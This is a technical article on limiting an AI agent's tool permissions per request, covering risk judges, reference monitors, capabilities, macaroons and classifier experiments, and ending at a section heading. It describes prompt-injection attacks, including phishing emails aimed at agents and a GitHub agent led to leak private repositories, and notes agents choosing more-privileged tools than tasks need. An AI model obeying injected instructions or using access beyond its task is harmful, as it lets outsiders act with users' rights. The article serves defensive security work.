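# Setting an AI agent's tool permissions for each request by a prior risk judgment

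## Agents, tools and permissions chosen for one request

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. Willison (2025) adopts nearly the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is any operation that the model can run through ordinary software, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or paying a bill. Companies typically give an agent the same set of tools for every task. Alternatively, a separate component can choose a new set of permissions for each request before the agent starts work. A permission here means the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as sending email outside the company.

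Consider an office assistant that can read email, files and the calendar, send email to colleagues and to outsiders, and pay invoices. Its user, an office manager, types three requests one morning:

- (A) "What meetings do I have on Friday?"
- (B) "Tell Jane I will be 15 minutes late"
- (C) "Deal with what the caterer's email asks for"

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for programmers, describes the loop. For request A, the application sends the model the user's question and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured message that names the calendar tool and supplies Friday's date. The application extracts the date, looks up the calendar and sends the entries back. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or writes its answer.

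A model's tool call has no effect until a program outside the model runs it. For a few tools, such as web search, that program runs on Anthropic's servers; for most, it belongs to whoever built the application. Either way, code outside the model can block the call before it takes effect. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, likewise treat a model's choice of tool as only a proposal and say the surrounding system still has to decide whether anyone authorized the action.

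### Why agents hold more than they need

That code often blocks very little, because developers tend to fix an agent's tools and credentials when they configure it. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, describes the result as a set that covers whatever the role might ever need. The assistant can therefore pay invoices even when the request is only to read out Friday's meetings.

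Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies give human staff access by role because nobody could reset it for every task, and that they extended the same compromise to agents. A narrow list of permissions is also harder to write for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions at installation. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed function, only a task in natural language that can change from one message to the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that a general-purpose agent picks its tools at runtime and works across several systems, each with its own access controls. For these reasons, companies rarely apply least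 privilege to agents, the old security rule that a program should hold only the rights its job requires.

Survey figures support this, though vendors paid for them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of 228 IT and security professionals said agents often receive more access than necessary, and 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Alger's *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (2026) reports on research by Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates, which found that a third of agents had least-privilege access, yet 94% of respondents felt confident that their agents had no more access than they needed.

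Agents use permissions they don't need, even when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 agents across 544 scenarios, and 6 of them chose a more privileged tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can misuse any permissions the agent holds that the request doesn't need. Language models process text with no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for attacks on agents. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction.

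In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a trainee might try to persuade the office assistant to make a payment that the trainee has no right to make. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads later, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The user is innocent and usually unaware of the attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the direct form to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues (2023).

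Combined with standing permissions, this makes even request A risky. Anyone outside the company can send a calendar invitation. If the agent follows an instruction in one, it can use any of its tools, including external email and payments, although the user only asked about Friday. Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorization because it lets an outsider with no account or rights act with the user's rights.

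Criminals have started trying to attack AI agents through email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at human readers and AI assistants at once. Two weeks later, another security company, Sublime Security, observed an invoice fraud campaign, which Trent (2026) describes in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails typically went to financial controllers, with invoices of around $88,000, and also targeted agents that summarize email or act on it. Request C exposes an agent to this kind of attack.

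### Judging the request first

Per-request permissions attack the problem from the side of what the agent holds. The process has five steps.

1. A request arrives, along with the identity of the person who sent it.
2. A judge reads the request. The judge is a component separate from the agent, and it can be a trained classifier, a language model or a plain rule. In *ToolFence* (2026) it is a language model that runs before the agent has seen any outside content. It receives the authenticated request and descriptions of the tools, and its job is to output the minimum set of capabilities that the request requires.
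3. The system issues a grant, meaning the set of permissions the agent receives for this request. In Noyan's example, an engineering department's agent has to summarize a page of the company wiki. It receives the right to read the wiki and nothing else, although its role would allow twelve other tools.
4. A reference monitor enforces the grant. This is ordinary code outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs and blocks whatever the grant does not cover.
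5. The system may change the grant while the task is under way, or when the user asks for something further.

Adjusting an agent's permissions is difficult when the user makes a new request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs write access, but its working memory already contains text from the page, some of which a stranger may have written. Clearing the memory and reassessing the permissions is secure but discards useful context. Christodorescu and colleagues consider how to adjust the permissions safely with the untrusted text still in memory an open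 research question.

Noyan argues for the design on the grounds that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however clever the attacker or the agent. An instruction in a calendar invitation may still fool the assistant during request A, but the payment fails at step 4. This protection does not extend to the permissions that the grant includes.

### Before the agent proposes, or after

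Many systems instead wait until the agent proposes an action before deciding whether to allow it. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, lets internal operations such as memory lookup run freely. For external actions such as sending an email, the agent by default shows the user the proposed action and its arguments, and the user approves or denies it.

There is a good case for waiting until the tool call to judge risk. Surapani and colleagues use that moment as their basic unit of analysis because the system can then examine who is asking, what exactly the action is and where the idea for it came from. A judge at step 2 has to predict from one sentence, without the recipient and amount that a reviewer would see at the tool call.

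But the later check happens after the agent has read outside content, so the proposal may itself be the product of an injection. If the agent gets to explain why it needs a permission, the injection may have shaped that explanation too. Noyan keeps the agent out of the judgment on the ground that a compromised agent would invent justifications. A prior judge has seen no outside content from the task, but it knows less than a later reviewer. Anyone who can influence the wording of the request can also influence the prior judge's decision.

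The per-request design also checks every call, but the reference monitor at step 4 only compares the call with an existing grant. It does not reassess whether the action seems reasonable. A designer can also require human approval for payments.

### Notation

Write $x$ for a request. Then:

- $N(x)$ is the set of permissions that $x$ needs.
- $J(x)$ is the set that the judge allows after reading $x$.
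- $C$ is the ceiling, a fixed limit on permissions that no judgment about a request can exceed. It usually follows from the user's role.
- $G(x)$ is the grant, the permissions in both $J(x)$ and $C$:

$$G(x) = J(x) \cap C$$

For the office manager, $C$ contains all six of the assistant's permissions. For a trainee, it might contain five, all except payments. Even if the trainee persuades the judge to allow everything, the assistant gets only those five.

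The role ceiling alone is imprecise because it is the same for every request. Noyan estimated how much excess permission it leaves, using a set of tasks for an invented company and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with an agent that holds all 15, role ceilings removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and ceilings together with a classifier as judge removed 84.4%. The 84.4% figure counts wrongly withheld permissions as removed, so a judge that granted nothing would score 100%.

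We therefore need to count mistakes in both directions. An over-grant is a permission that the agent receives although the task does not need it or the requester is not entitled to it. An under-grant is a permission that the system withholds although the task needs it and the requester is entitled to it. When the requester is entitled to every permission the task needs, the over-grants are $G(x) \setminus N(x)$, the permissions granted but not needed, and the under-grants are $N(x) \setminus G(x)$, the permissions needed but not granted. When a trainee asks the assistant to pay a bill, the task needs the payment permission but the trainee is not entitled to it, so granting it is an over-grant and withholding it is not an under-grant.

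### Three requests, one of them open

For the office manager's requests, the needs look like this:

| Request | Needs settled by the wording | Needs that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| A: Friday's meetings | read calendar | none |
| B: message to Jane | send internal email | none |
| C: the caterer's email | read email | possibly any of the other five |

So $N(A)$ is {read calendar} and $N(B)$ is {send internal email}, given that Jane is a colleague. A judge can get both right from the sentence alone. But if it grants {read calendar} for request B, it makes one over-grant and one under-grant, and the agent can't email Jane about the delay.

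Unlike the earlier requests, request C is a data-dependent task, one whose required actions become known only after the agent has read some content. The caterer may want a headcount, which requires an external email, or the list of allergies, which requires opening a file first, or payment of an invoice. $N(C)$ has a definite value, but nobody knows it until the agent has read the caterer's email. The problem is worse because an outsider writes that email. A judge that grants only {read email} will probably leave the job undone, and one that grants all six permissions gives the agent the same access as the standing-permission agent.

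Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks in AgentDojo by how much each request leaves open. Some requests specify the action and its details. Others specify the action but leave details to a file, such as a request to pay a bill whose amount the agent has to look up. The most open ones, like request C, leave the action itself to outside content. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini with no defense, a standard set of injections succeeded in 87.5% of cases on the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more precise kinds. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the same injections almost never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.3% overall), so these rates are a poor guide to agents in general. The ordering is more useful, and it also held on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

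The benchmarks used to test most defenses contain few open requests. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require planning during the run. They built 60 new tasks that all require it, and defenses that commit to a plan at the start lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore mostly evidence about requests like A and B.

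### Measuring what happens in a run

Researchers can count over-grants and under-grants without running the agent. Two other measures require running it under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues' original definition of utility under attack also required that the attack leave no side effects. Later papers such as *Kairos* (2026) count only completed tasks, which makes some figures hard to compare. Researchers also report benign utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes when it is not under attack.

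Attack success rate alone is an incomplete measure of a defense, because an assistant that refuses all work scores zero. In *CT0* (2026), a guard built on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard. Security and utility can also improve together. With the defense in *Kairos*, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 47.0% to 2.7% while utility under attack rose from 59.8% to 69.5%, presumably because an agent that ignores the attacker is more likely to finish the task. On more open-ended tasks, the same defense reduced utility under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%.

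Fewer over-grants do not always mean fewer successful attacks, because some attacks need only the tools that the task requires. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple form of prior judgment, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and attack success fell to 7.5%. In 17% of their test cases, however, the tools that the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack, a limit that better judgment cannot remove. If the caterer's email does contain a bill, the assistant needs the payment permission to deal with it, and that permission also lets it pay a forged bill.

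## Least privilege and capabilities in earlier security research

Security researchers were already dealing with permissions that allow more than their purpose requires in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and run programs that others had written. Their work gives a standard for judging permissions and a way to make them much narrower than "may pay invoices".

### What a good grant looks like

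Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list eight design principles, and three of them bear directly on grants.

The best known is least privilege, which they describe as working with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In our notation, that means $G(x) = N(x)$. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also helps after an incident, because investigators only have to examine the programs that held the misused right. If every agent in a company can pay invoices, any of them could have made a fraudulent payment.

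Under fail-safe defaults, a system starts from no access and lists what it allows, rather than starting from full access and listing what it forbids. The argument for this is that people notice mistakes sooner. If the judge leaves "send internal email" off the list of permissions for request B, the office manager soon finds out that Jane never got the message. Nobody would notice that "pay invoices" was missing from a list of prohibitions until an attacker made a payment.

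Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The reference monitor does this for tool calls. But Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since somebody may have changed the user's rights in the meantime. A per-request grant is such a result. If the system issues a grant at 11:55 and at noon the office manager loses the right to pay invoices, the system has to update the grant.

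Complete mediation also depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is much harder with an agent. The monitor can detect that the agent is trying to make a payment, but the call alone doesn't show whether the office manager or an email prompted it.

In practice, few systems come close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Excess permissions persist partly because their holders rarely use them, so they cause no visible trouble.

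### Capabilities

Many systems keep, for each file, a list of the people who may use it. When a program opens a file by name, the operating system checks whether the person running the program is on the list.

Researchers at MIT proposed a different arrangement in 1966. Their system keeps a list of capabilities for each running program. Each capability names one object, such as a block of memory, and authorizes the program to read, write or execute it. The program refers to capabilities only by their position in the list, as in "write to item 4". Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" because a program can't create one for an object it has no right to, and can't reach an object that is not on its list.

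The MIT design also lets one program start another with a shorter list of capabilities, which the researchers intended for debugging. A programmer who tests faulty code doesn't want it to destroy permanent files, so the debugger runs the code with a few selected capabilities, some with reduced rights. For example, the debugger might be able to read and write a block of memory but pass on only the right to read it. The debugger cannot pass on any right it lacks. If the code under test tries to use something outside its list, the system suspends it and returns control to the debugger.

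### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story that convinced Hardy that capabilities were needed, when they had looked elegant but not obviously necessary. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in the directory SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.

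The SYSX directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

None of the obvious repairs solved the problem. If the compiler refused to write any output file in SYSX, it would block users who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only BILL, the other sensitive files in SYSX would remain exposed, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose whether to act on its own license or on the user's rights, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and files were not the only things that needed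 protection. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which to use for a given file. A program in this position is a confused deputy. The compiler's license is an example of what security researchers now call ambient authority, which means rights that apply to whatever a program does without the program having to select them.

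With capabilities, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and for nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user who has no right to write to BILL cannot pass a capability to write to it, so the compiler needs no rule about BILL.

### An agent with the user's credentials

When the office assistant reads email, it holds the office manager's credentials, much as the compiler held its license. An attacker who emails the office manager has no right to make payments, just as the Tymshare user had no right to overwrite BILL. But the attacker can supply an account number to the assistant, which has the authority to pay. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. An inbox is particularly hard to secure because it is both a resource to protect and a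 source of untrusted text. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who delegated authority to whom separately from where each piece of content came from, and checking both before a tool call.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a reported case on GitHub in which an attacker's instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A common type of access token gives a coding assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token restricted to reading that repository would have stopped the attack, but it would not let the agent repair a failing build if the user asked for that next.

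Replacing the assistant's credentials with capabilities would help less than it helped the compiler. A programmer had decided in advance that the compiler would use one capability for statistics and another for debugging output. An agent makes that kind of choice while it runs, and an email can influence the choice. If the assistant holds a capability to pay any invoice, a forged invoice can still misdirect it. An attacker has much less to gain if the capability only allows payments of up to $900 to the account already on file for the caterer. Most of an agent's protection therefore comes from how narrow the capability is, and someone has to narrow it for each request.

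### Attenuation and macaroons

Attenuation is the rule that a holder of authority may pass on less than it has, but never more. This rule applied to the debugger at MIT, and the ceiling $C$ applies it to the judge.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a practical way to enforce attenuation across online services. A macaroon is a credential similar to the cookie that keeps someone logged in to a website, except that any holder can add restrictions, known as caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

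The mechanism uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. A service with secret key $K$ creates a macaroon by choosing a random identifier $r$ and computing

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, r)$$

To add the caveat $c_1$, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one. The same step works for every later caveat:

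$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveats and only the newest code.

Birgisson and colleagues illustrate this with a storage service that divides its data into numbered chunks. The first macaroon, with code $s_0$, gives access to everything. Somebody adds the caveat "chunks 100 to 500" and gets $s_1$, then adds "read only" and gets $s_2$. A person who receives this third macaroon can't remove "read only", because that would require $s_1$, which can't be worked out from $s_2$. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the whole chain from $K$ and compares the result with the code on the macaroon. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding "chunks 1 to 1,000" would not widen access.

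For request B, the mail service could issue a macaroon for the office manager's account. Once the judge has read the request, ordinary code could add the caveats "send only", "recipient is Jane" and "expires in ten minutes", then give the restricted macaroon to the agent. An injected instruction might lead the agent to try another recipient, but the mail service would refuse. Macaroons take so little computation that a service can issue ones that last only seconds, and some agent designs use short-lived credentials for the same purpose.

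A caveat can also require proof from a third party. In the storage example, an online forum shares a chunk with a user named Bob on the condition that a separate login service confirms who he is. A company could use this kind of caveat to require a supervisor's approval for payments.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, since the check requires $K$. The service can enforce a caveat only if the request or a third party's proof contains the necessary information. It can compare a recipient, an amount or a time with the caveat, but it can't determine whether the office manager would have wanted a particular email sent. The mechanism also doesn't specify who picks the caveats.

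### When the user's choice is the permission

A user's choices can determine a program's permissions. When someone selects a file in an "Open" window, the program can receive access to that file and no other. Selecting the file also grants the permission, which is known as granting by designation.

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extend this from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. Their operating system supplies buttons that apps can place in their own screens. Tapping the camera button lets the app take a picture without a further prompt. They contrast this with permission lists at installation, which few people read, and with pop-up prompts. People learn to click prompts away because a prompt seems pointless when they have just asked for the thing.

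A tap can serve as permission only if it comes from the user and the user saw what they were tapping. The operating system therefore prevents apps from altering or covering the button. It also keeps the button inactive until it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't put it under the user's finger just before they tap something else. In two studies, with 139 and 186 participants, this approach matched people's expectations better than the permission systems of the time.

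A typed request can do part of the same job. Roesner and colleagues allow the spoken command "Take a picture" to work as a grant, but it is a fixed phrase whose meaning the designers settled in advance. Request A is close to this, since there is little doubt about what "meetings" and "Friday" refer to. In request B, something has to match "Jane" with an address, and the company may employ two Janes. Unlike a file picker, a sentence always needs some interpretation of this kind, and the interpreter can get it wrong.

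Reliable information from outside the model can catch some of these errors. Christodorescu and colleagues point to SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. An office assistant could similarly check "Jane" against the people the office manager usually writes to, or show a list and let the manager click the right name.

Designation covers only part of Request C. The office manager has pointed to the caterer's email, which justifies reading it, but the caterer, or someone posing as the caterer, chooses any further action. A word processor doesn't gain access to every file that a document mentions, and likewise the assistant should get only {read email} and ask the user before doing anything else. A similar problem arises if the office manager pastes a paragraph from an email into the request, because the user then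 submits an outsider's words as part of their own request.

### A classifier that answers for the user

Another problem with designation, according to Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, is that phone apps use sensitive data far too often to tie each use to a tap, and many legitimate uses happen without any action by the user. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), they instead trained a classifier to decide on the user's behalf, which is the closest precedent for a machine judge.

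Researchers installed a modified version of Android on the phones of 131 people and collected data for an average of 32 days each. Apps requested sensitive data, such as location or text messages, about once every six seconds per phone. About once a day, each participant saw a prompt describing a request that an app had just made and answered whether they would have allowed it. Of the 4,224 answers, 60% were refusals.

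The classifier predicted these answers from the type of permission, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, and how often the participant had refused in similar situations. Similarity depended partly on which app was on the screen at the time. Surprisingly, the requesting app's name did not improve the predictions.

Wijesekera and colleagues compared the classifier with Android's newer policy, which prompts the user the first time an app requests a type of data and applies the user's answer from then on. The error rates below include separate figures for people who refused between 10% and 90% of requests and for people who nearly always gave the same answer.

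| Share of decisions | Ask on first use | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in either direction | 15.38% | 7.76% |
| Allowed against the user's wishes | 10.01% | 4.2% |
| Wrong, for people who varied their answers | 35.51% | 24.55% |
| Wrong, for people who rarely did | 6.67% | 0.80% |

The overall error rate was low in large part because 53% of participants hardly varied their answers. For the others, the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time.

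It also asked more questions at first, 24 per person compared with 12. The researchers then tried to reduce the number of questions by starting from other people's answers and asking a new user only about combinations of app, permission and visibility that had not come up before. Accuracy reached 96.8% after 12 questions, compared with 66.6% without any answers from the new user.

The system can also ask the user when it is unsure. The classifier attaches a probability to each prediction, and the researchers treated probabilities below 60% as low confidence. Only 10 of the 131 participants had any low-confidence predictions. Median accuracy was about 60% for those 10 and 98% for everyone else, so the classifier's confidence was a good guide to whose decisions it could predict.

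These errors correspond closely to over-grants and under-grants, except that the standard is what the user wanted rather than what a task needed. Wijesekera and colleagues consider the over-grants worse, because a user can allow access later but can't take back data an app has already received.

The results probably overstate how well a machine judge would work for agents. Participants knew the phone would deliver the data whatever they answered, so refusing never broke an app. People might refuse less often if it did. The classifier also ruled on a single access as it happened, while a prior judge has to predict everything a task will require.

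More importantly, the study assumed that nobody was trying to fool the classifier. The researchers ran a preliminary test of every combination of app-controlled inputs in their data and found no clear way for an app to gain access. But an app controls little more than the timing of its request, while someone attacking an agent's judge may control the text the judge reads.

Even a low error rate can be too high when a system makes many decisions. At one request every six seconds, wrongly allowing 4.2% of requests would cause about 600 unwanted disclosures a day. An agent makes far fewer tool calls, but a wrongly allowed call may be a payment.

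### Taking the choice away from the program

Classical capability systems rely on each program to manage its own capabilities. The debugger determines which capabilities the code under test receives, and Hardy's compiler selects which capability to use for each file. This is reasonable when a programmer can read the code and see what it will do. But an agent's choices depend on the text it reads, some of which may come from an attacker.

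Teaching an agent to resist attacks doesn't make it as reliable as the components that earlier security designs trusted. Christodorescu and colleagues compare such an agent with a processor feature that stops a computer from running data as code. Other defenses build on this feature because it works every time, and they would be weaker if it worked only with some probability. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions still lets an attacker use the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defenses on a component that works only some of the time.

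Something outside the agent therefore has to decide its permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* builds on research since 2004 into pricing access by its risk. It treats the model that plans the agent's actions, and everything that model reads, as potentially adversarial. The agent may ask for more authority, but a separate issuer approves the credentials within limits that people have set. The design also treats any language model that advises the issuer as potentially adversarial. By that standard, a language model that judges risk should not make the final decision either, which is a strong reason to put a fixed limit on the permissions it can grant.

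Least privilege limits rights to those needed for "the job", but an operating system in 1975 had no description of the job. It had only a user, a program and some file names, so administrators assigned rights by user or by program. Agents make this part of the problem easier because people describe the job in their requests. For example, "Summarize the open issues in this repository" is enough to show that the agent doesn't need to change anything or access any other repository.

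When a request is clearly worded, as A and B are, the system can grant permissions based on the task instead of the role. Many requests are less precise, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the context that would clarify them often contains untrusted text.

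## Predicting which permissions a task needs

If the request $x$ describes the job, the judge has to predict $N(x)$, the permissions the job needs, from the request's wording. Researchers can score these predictions by comparing $J(x)$ with the right answer for many requests.

### Letting the model pick its tools

The simplest judge is the agent's own model. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this approach in AgentDojo in 2024, as a defense called the tool filter. The model receives the user's request and a description of every tool, and lists the tools it predicts it will need. The software then removes all the others before the agent starts reading emails or web pages. For request A, only the calendar tool would remain.

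The filter allows or blocks whole tools, so an agent that may send email can send it to anyone. The model also chooses tools only once, so any needed tool it leaves out stays unavailable for the rest of the run. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) reran the filter with GPT-4o in *AgenTRIM*. Attack success fell from 24.3% to 4.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 71.1% to 62.8%.

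### A classifier trained on one company's tasks

AgentDojo scores whole runs, so its results don't show whether the filter or the agent caused a failure. In September 2026, Noyan tested the judge alone, using 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Noyan used 500 for training and 100 for testing. Each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it requires, out of 15. A language model produced the labels from the company's written policy, and an independent expert who relabeled tasks agreed almost completely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement).

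The main judge is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Noyan fine-tuned it to take a task description and output 15 scores between 0 and 1, one for each permission. A higher score means more confidence that the task needs the permission. Training took about fourteen minutes on a single T4, a modest graphics chip.

To turn the scores into permissions, Noyan sorted the permissions into three risk tiers and required more confidence for the riskier ones. If $s_p(x)$ is the score of permission $p$ and $t_p$ is the threshold for its tier, then

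$$J(x) = \{\,p : s_p(x) \ge t_p\,\}$$

In the main comparison, the thresholds were 0.7 for high-risk permissions, 0.5 for medium and 0.3 for low. If the office assistant's judge gave 0.6 to both "pay invoices" (high risk) and "read calendar" (low risk), the assistant could read the calendar but not pay invoices.

Noyan compared this classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025. Haiku received the list of permissions and six worked examples, and gave a confidence value for each permission. A third judge, included as a minimum baseline, used only word and word-pair frequencies, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

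| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.702 | 0.886 | 0.881 |
| Macro-precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Tasks with an over-grant | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Severity-weighted over-grants per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |

For a single permission, precision $P$ is the share of grants that the tasks needed, and recall $R$ is the share of needs that the judge granted. F1 combines them:

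$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 15 permissions, so a rare permission counts as much as a common one. The two language models have nearly the same macro-F1, but they make opposite mistakes. Haiku grants permissions that aren't needed on 42% of tasks, while the classifier grants fewer permissions and leaves 21% of tasks without one they need. The F1 scores are therefore of very little use to a company choosing between them.

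The other figures are also rough. With only 100 test tasks, a measured rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 30%.

### Weighting the mistakes

Permission to pay invoices is worse to grant by mistake than permission to read a calendar. Noyan's severity-weighted measure therefore gives each over-grant 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk tier, adds up the points for each task and averages the totals over all tasks.

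Imagine that the office assistant's judge handles four requests. On one it wrongly adds "pay invoices" (3 points), on another it wrongly adds "read calendar" (1 point), and on the remaining two it adds nothing unnecessary. The result is

$$\frac{3 + 1 + 0 + 0}{4} = 1.0$$

Haiku scored 1.12 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.63. Dividing each score by the share of tasks with an over-grant gives about 2.7 points per affected task for both models. The classifier therefore over-grants on fewer tasks than Haiku, but its over-grants are about as severe.

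The measure ignores under-grants, so the word-frequency judge can beat Haiku on it while leaving 43% of tasks without a permission they need.

### No threshold was good enough

Raising the thresholds trades over-grants for under-grants. Noyan tried six settings on both models:

| Thresholds (high / medium / low risk) | Classifier: severity | Classifier: tasks with under-grants | Classifier: precision | Haiku: severity | Haiku: tasks with under-grants | Haiku: precision |
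|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 0.898 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 0.885 | 1.26 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

Before running the experiments, Noyan committed to a standard for real deployment that required under-grants on fewer than 10% of tasks and macro-precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The classifier reached the required precision at two settings, but it left 21% and 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Haiku never reached that precision. Its lowest under-grant rate was 10%, at the loosest thresholds, where its precision fell to 0.697.

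At the 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 setting, which Noyan recommends as the best compromise, three permissions (reading databases, email and the company wiki) account for 58% of the classifier's over-grants. Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the model. "Read databases" covers both harmless and sensitive data, and no classifier can allow one without the other if they share a label. Noyan proposes splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data.

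One experiment supports this diagnosis. When Noyan used a fixed list of allowed cases instead of the classifier for decisions about external email, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and under-grants fell from 21% to 18%.

But coarse permissions explain the over-grants better than they explain the under-grants, which were spread almost evenly across twelve permissions. Noyan reports that permissions with few examples in the dataset caused the most errors, so more training data might also help. Noyan did not test whether the classifier would work for a department absent from its training data.

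### How much exposure prediction removes

The figures of 27.9% and 84.4% for removed permissions come from the same experiment, at the recommended thresholds. An agent with all 15 permissions holds four high-risk, eight medium-risk and three low-risk ones:

$$4 \times 3 + 8 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 31 \text{ points}$$

Role ceilings removed 8.65 of these points on average, and ceilings together with the classifier removed 26.15.

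The classifier alone removed 84.2%, so the ceilings added only 0.2 percentage points. That gain came entirely from two test tasks where the ceiling wrongly removed a permission that the classifier had granted and the task needed. Both removals counted as improvements on this measure, although they raised the share of tasks with under-grants from 21% to 23%.

A judge that granted exactly what each task needed could score only slightly better than the classifier. The classifier left an average of 4.89 of the 31 points per task, of which 0.53 were over-grants, so the tasks needed at least 4.36 points on average. A perfect judge could therefore remove at most 26.64 points, or 86%, compared with the classifier's 84%. A judge could score higher only by denying permissions that tasks needed.

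The comparison with role ceilings is more informative, because that gap is far too large to come from wrongly removed permissions. Most of what a role allows is irrelevant to any one task, and a classifier that needs little compute can recognize much of it. But every task in the dataset is legitimate, so the result applies to honest users whose requests have not been manipulated.

### Choosing from a menu

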